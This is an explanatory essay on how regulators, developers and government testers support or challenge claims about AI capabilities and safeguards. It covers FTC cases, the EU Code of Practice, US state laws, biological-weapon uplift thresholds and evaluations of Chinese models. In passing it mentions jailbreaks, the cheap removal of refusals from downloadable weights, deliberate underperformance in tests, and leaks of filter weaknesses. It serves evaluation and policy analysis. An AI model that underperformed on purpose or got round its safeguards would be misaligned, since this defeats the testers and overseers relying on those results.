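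DoNotPay sold a subscription chatbot that produced legal documents, which it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in a 2024 complaint that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's output was as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to check its quality. The FTC did not have to measure how often the documents were bad or prove that the chatbot could never write a good one. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the final 2025 order bars it from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer.

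A convincing test would have had to cover the range of the claim. If DoNotPay had given lawyers and the chatbot the same 200 parking appeals, and blind graders had rated the results equally, the result would have supported a claim about parking appeals but only weakly supported one about lawyers in general, who also handle assault cases and commercial contracts.

Workado claimed that its tool could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. In a 2025 case against the company, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. Random guessing would score about 50% on a test with equal numbers of AI and human texts. According to the FTC, the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing, although Workado had told customers that its developers used a wide range of material, including blog posts.

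Therefore, even a genuine high score on academic essays may not have supported the advertisement. Proper evidence need not have been expensive, since a test on 1,000 representative texts would have had a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points if the tool had classified 980 of them correctly. The FTC's final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about such a tool's effectiveness when it makes the claim.

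Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff, made a claim that is much harder to test. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated, said the figures were probably inaccurate, and reached a settlement with the company in 2024. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no fine.

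By the rule of three, supporting a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 summaries without a single critical hallucination. At five minutes per summary, a clinician would need 25,000 hours to check them all against patients' records. The result also depends on which errors count as "critical", since a narrow enough definition can make almost any rate look small. The settlement sensibly requires Pieces either to explain what such a figure means and how it calculated it, or to have an independent auditor support the claim.

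### Who bears the uncertainty

A company accused of generating illegal material usually benefits when investigators can't find an illegal output, even if they searched poorly. But a lack of evidence hurts a company that has advertised a low error rate nobody has properly tested.

Evidence that a product could be misused may also not be enough. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate detailed but false customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set aside its order, reasoning that the possibility of misuse did not make the service unlawful. That reasoning would not help a company whose product had already generated images that are illegal in themselves, but it matters for tools whose outputs are unlawful only when used to deceive.

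A promise that a safeguard works is also a claim about what a product can do. If the developer of an image generator advertised that it could not make child sexual abuse imagery, the FTC could ask for the tests behind that claim. The most direct test is to try to generate such imagery, and an American developer without a legal exemption would risk prosecution by running it.

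## Capability thresholds in rules for frontier models

Advertising law requires evidence once a company has made a claim, but the European Union, California and New York require developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) to look for dangerous abilities whether or not they have advertised anything. Some of these duties depend on what a model can do, so somebody has to test the model, compare the result with a threshold and decide what to do if the test is inconclusive.

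### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, Article 51 also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations qualifies. The developer of such a model can argue that it is an exception, but this is close to an inability claim, which the developer has to support with evidence and the European Commission can reject. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users, but then the Commission has to argue that the model qualifies.

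Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) sets out the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. Its safety chapter names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, at least partly in terms of capabilities, and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

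The Code's rules on elicitation address the main weaknesses in arguments that a model lacks a capability. Testers must minimise under-elicitation, guard against deliberate underperformance and match the effort that people misusing the model could realistically make. The developer must then add a safety margin for whatever the tests missed and for improvements after release. But the Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so two companies with identical scores could make different decisions and both comply.

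Developers run most of the tests that count. Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to run its own evaluations, or appoint experts to run them, when a developer's documents are not enough or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. If a model did something even once in a logged evaluation, that would refute its developer's report that it can't. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API, or deeper technical access that includes the source code. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

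### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law leaves capability thresholds to these large developers, who must each publish a framework containing the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Roughly, that means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to hire any.

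The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A developer that runs a weak test and honestly reports that the model failed it has probably not broken the law, even if it later learns that someone got the model to perform the task. The state has to prove that the statement was misleading, and the law does not require the developer to prove that the model was safe.

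The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have considered whether the release itself was too dangerous. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

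Both states therefore leave the thresholds, the tests and the first judgement to the developer, and rely on publication to expose bad ones.

### Crossing a threshold and failing to rule it out

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it completes some task at least 30% of the time, and runs the test ten times. With no successes, the developer can rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. With six or more, the developer can conclude with the same confidence that the model crosses the threshold. One to five successes support neither conclusion. With 100 attempts, 23 to 38 successes would be inconclusive.

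More attempts reduce the random error, but not the doubt about elicitation, which affects only the conclusion that the model falls short.

A developer's policy has to specify what happens when a test doesn't show whether a model crosses the threshold. If the policy requires protections only once a test shows that the model crosses it, the model is released without them after an inconclusive test. If the policy requires protections unless the developer can rule out that the model crosses the threshold, they apply after the same test.

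Anthropic took the cautious course with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the model's system card, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of 13 points. The ratio of the two scores, which Anthropic calls uplift, was 2.53. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would be acceptable and that 5 or more could mean significant additional risk.

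The result was just inside the acceptable range, but the two margins of error allowed a ratio anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and applied the stricter protections without concluding that it had. That was the right reading of such a small trial. No method for measuring uplift is settled yet, and NIST, the US government's standards agency, is taking comments on draft guidance for evaluating it until 22 February 2027.

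### Mythos 5.2 and biological weapons

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. According to a commentary on gentic.news, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, but applied the protections for both. A mistake about CB-2 would therefore not have left the model without the CB-2 protections.

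In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that tests like these would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

The doubt is reasonable. Nobody can ask a model to make a weapon that doesn't exist yet, so a judgement about CB-2 has to rest on related tasks and on experts' opinions of the answers. Success at a long project can also rise much faster than skill at its parts. If a model gets each step of a ten-step project right 70% of the time, it will finish the project about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it will finish about 35% of the time. A developer that tested only the whole project could therefore get a reassuring result from one model and an alarming one from the next.

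The commentary on gentic.news argues that thresholds set at the point of serious danger bias developers towards finding that a model has not crossed them, and suggests adding intermediate warning levels. A rising score on the separate steps could serve as such a warning. This would help if ability grows gradually, but much less if a single new model went from below the warning level to above the threshold, which is the case that worries Mowshowitz. The developer would then discover both crossings in the same set of tests, possibly after people had started using the model.

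### Government tests in policy arguments

Governments sometimes act before a threshold decision is made. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to disable Mythos 5 and a related public model, Claude Fable 5, three days after Fable 5 came out. The department cited a reported jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) and wider concerns about foreign access to models with hacking skills. Anthropic complied within hours but disputed how serious the jailbreak was, and the shutdown lasted about two weeks. To judge how serious a jailbreak is, testers need to know how reliably it works and what it gives attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere.

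The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's NIST, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. It has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI combined results from nine benchmarks in five fields using item response theory, the standard formula for predicting exam results from ability and difficulty. It found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converted ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success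 on any task should be about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI estimated the lag in months by finding an older American model with a similar score, GPT-5.

DeepSeek's own report had put the model roughly level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI took some good precautions against choosing convenient tests. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two were not public: PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) and a set of ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science test to check that it had set the model up properly.

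Brand and Lambert (2026) object in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that three benchmarks explain the large gap. The published scores support this. GPT-5.5 was ahead by 33 to 39 percentage points on PortBench, the visual puzzles and a set of hacking challenges, and by no more than 7 points on the other six benchmarks. CAISI also ran only some of the hacking challenges on DeepSeek V4 and used the statistical model to estimate its results on the rest.

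The gap could still be real. A stronger model has little room to pull ahead near the top of an easy benchmark, and both models scored 96% on one of the maths tests. Two of the three hard tests were also private, so their questions were less likely to have leaked. However, a different selection of hard tests could easily change CAISI's eight-month figure by months.

Brand and Lambert also object to how CAISI elicited the models' capabilities. CAISI ran the models in a simple harness with a fixed budget, not in the coding software that developers train them to use. For PortBench and the hacking challenges, the budget was a million tokens, weighted by type. The AI Security Institute found that models do much better on hacking tasks with far larger budgets, so CAISI's scores are probably well below what either model could do. Better elicitation might not narrow the gap, though, because it would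 help the American models too. Brand and Lambert disagree about this, with Brand thinking open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does.

The statistical method, item response theory, is also in question. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmark data often differs from the exam data that statisticians designed the method for. CAISI's comparison had 35 models rather than a large group of students. Its version of the method also gives each model a single ability score, which fits badly if a model is excellent at maths but mediocre at hacking.

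Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also estimate the lag. The table lists their estimates alongside CAISI's, including two from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese model.

| Tester | What it compared | Lag behind leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
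| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, overall, from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |

American officials have used results like these to argue for different conclusions. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". In November 2026 a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party used newer results to warn that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. It cited NIST's finding that a model from Zhipu, the company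 behind GLM, was the best open-weight model yet at hacking.

NIST's finding isn't enough to support that argument, because it compares Zhipu's model with other open models, not with the American frontier. The committees have better evidence in an American developer's report that the model could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which was five months older. Epoch AI's estimate of a 6–7 month lag for GLM-5.3 is an average over several kinds of hacking task. Both could be right, since a model can be further behind on average than on its best task.

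A lag in months is a poor measure of danger because it can grow when American models improve, even if the Chinese model remains just as dangerous. Directly testing what the model can do is more useful. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has initial access.

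Kimi K3's failure on exploit tasks in the same assessment is much harder to interpret. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. If the tasks were a random sample of such problems, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would be about 7%. But the testers ran only a selection of evaluations because of how the model was hosted, and they call the results preliminary.

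Tests of safeguards on downloadable models have the same weakness. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that were not framed as malicious. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it used only prompts and anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. The House committees say that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newer model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

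### The dispute over evaluators' access

Whether outside tests can support a threshold decision depends on what the testers can access. Casper and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on black-box access for two main reasons. First, testers with the weights can search for failures far more efficiently, using gradients to find harmful inputs and fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities. Second, auditors also need "outside-the-box" access, meaning the developer's documentation, data and internal test results. Without it, an auditor may spend a week rediscovering a problem the company already knew about, or miss one that the model's training data would have suggested.

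Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to biology without a microscope. They cite precedents from other industries. EU law gives auditors of very large online platforms access to source code and relevant data, and assessments of high-risk medical devices can include the algorithms and training data. They also say that inspecting a model's internal activity can reveal harmful abilities however a company deploys the model. This claim is too optimistic because current methods can explain little of a large model. The argument for fine-tuning access is stronger, because fine-tuning requires no understanding of the network and directly raises the lower bound on the model's ability.

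Developers object mostly on grounds of security and trade secrets. An evaluator with access to a helpful-only model could use it for an attack, or leak a safety filter's weaknesses to people who would exploit them. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Guarding against these risks also takes staff time, which Charnock and colleagues accept as a real constraint.

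Their remedies come largely from other industries. A developer can let evaluators run fine-tuning or inspect activations through a controlled interface, so the weights never leave its servers. It can issue temporary accounts with limited permissions, log what evaluators do, and show sensitive documents only in a supervised room. A dedicated liaison and standard terms would cut the time staff spend negotiating each test. Some technical tools are not ready for routine use. Secure enclaves, which let two parties compute on data neither has to reveal, still require everyone to be online at once and struggle with very large computations.

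These remedies address the objection about stolen weights fairly well. They do less about an evaluator who learns how to defeat a safety filter, because the evaluator can still remember the method after leaving the supervised room.

The EU's Code requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define it in practical terms. It says only that the standard may be best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to three levels:

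- Best practice would mean black-box access and minimal information, and might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- The state of the art would mean grey-box access and substantial information, for a model with a significant jump in ability.
- More innovative processes would mean white-box access and full information, for a step change in ability or a release that depends on the results.

This is a proposal, not the Commission's reading. If the Commission accepted the lowest level for every model, companies could meet the Code's requirement with the kind of access that Casper and colleagues consider insufficient.

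Access had improved somewhat by January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues surveyed it. Evaluators could sometimes read a model's written reasoning, which can help them distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability. But most still had only black-box access and limited information, which they often couldn't verify, and they had days to do work that needed weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of this testing was voluntary, so a developer could decide how much access to give.

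Government testers now often get better access. CAISI ran its July 2026 capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters and other system-level safeguards turned off. The models' trained refusals were still in place, so even these scores may understate what the models can do.

More access doesn't guarantee deeper testing. CAISI had the full weights of GLM-5.2 on its own servers and could have fine-tuned the model or removed its refusals, but it tested only the version Z.ai released, with its trained safeguards active. An attacker who downloaded the same weights would have no reason to keep those safeguards.
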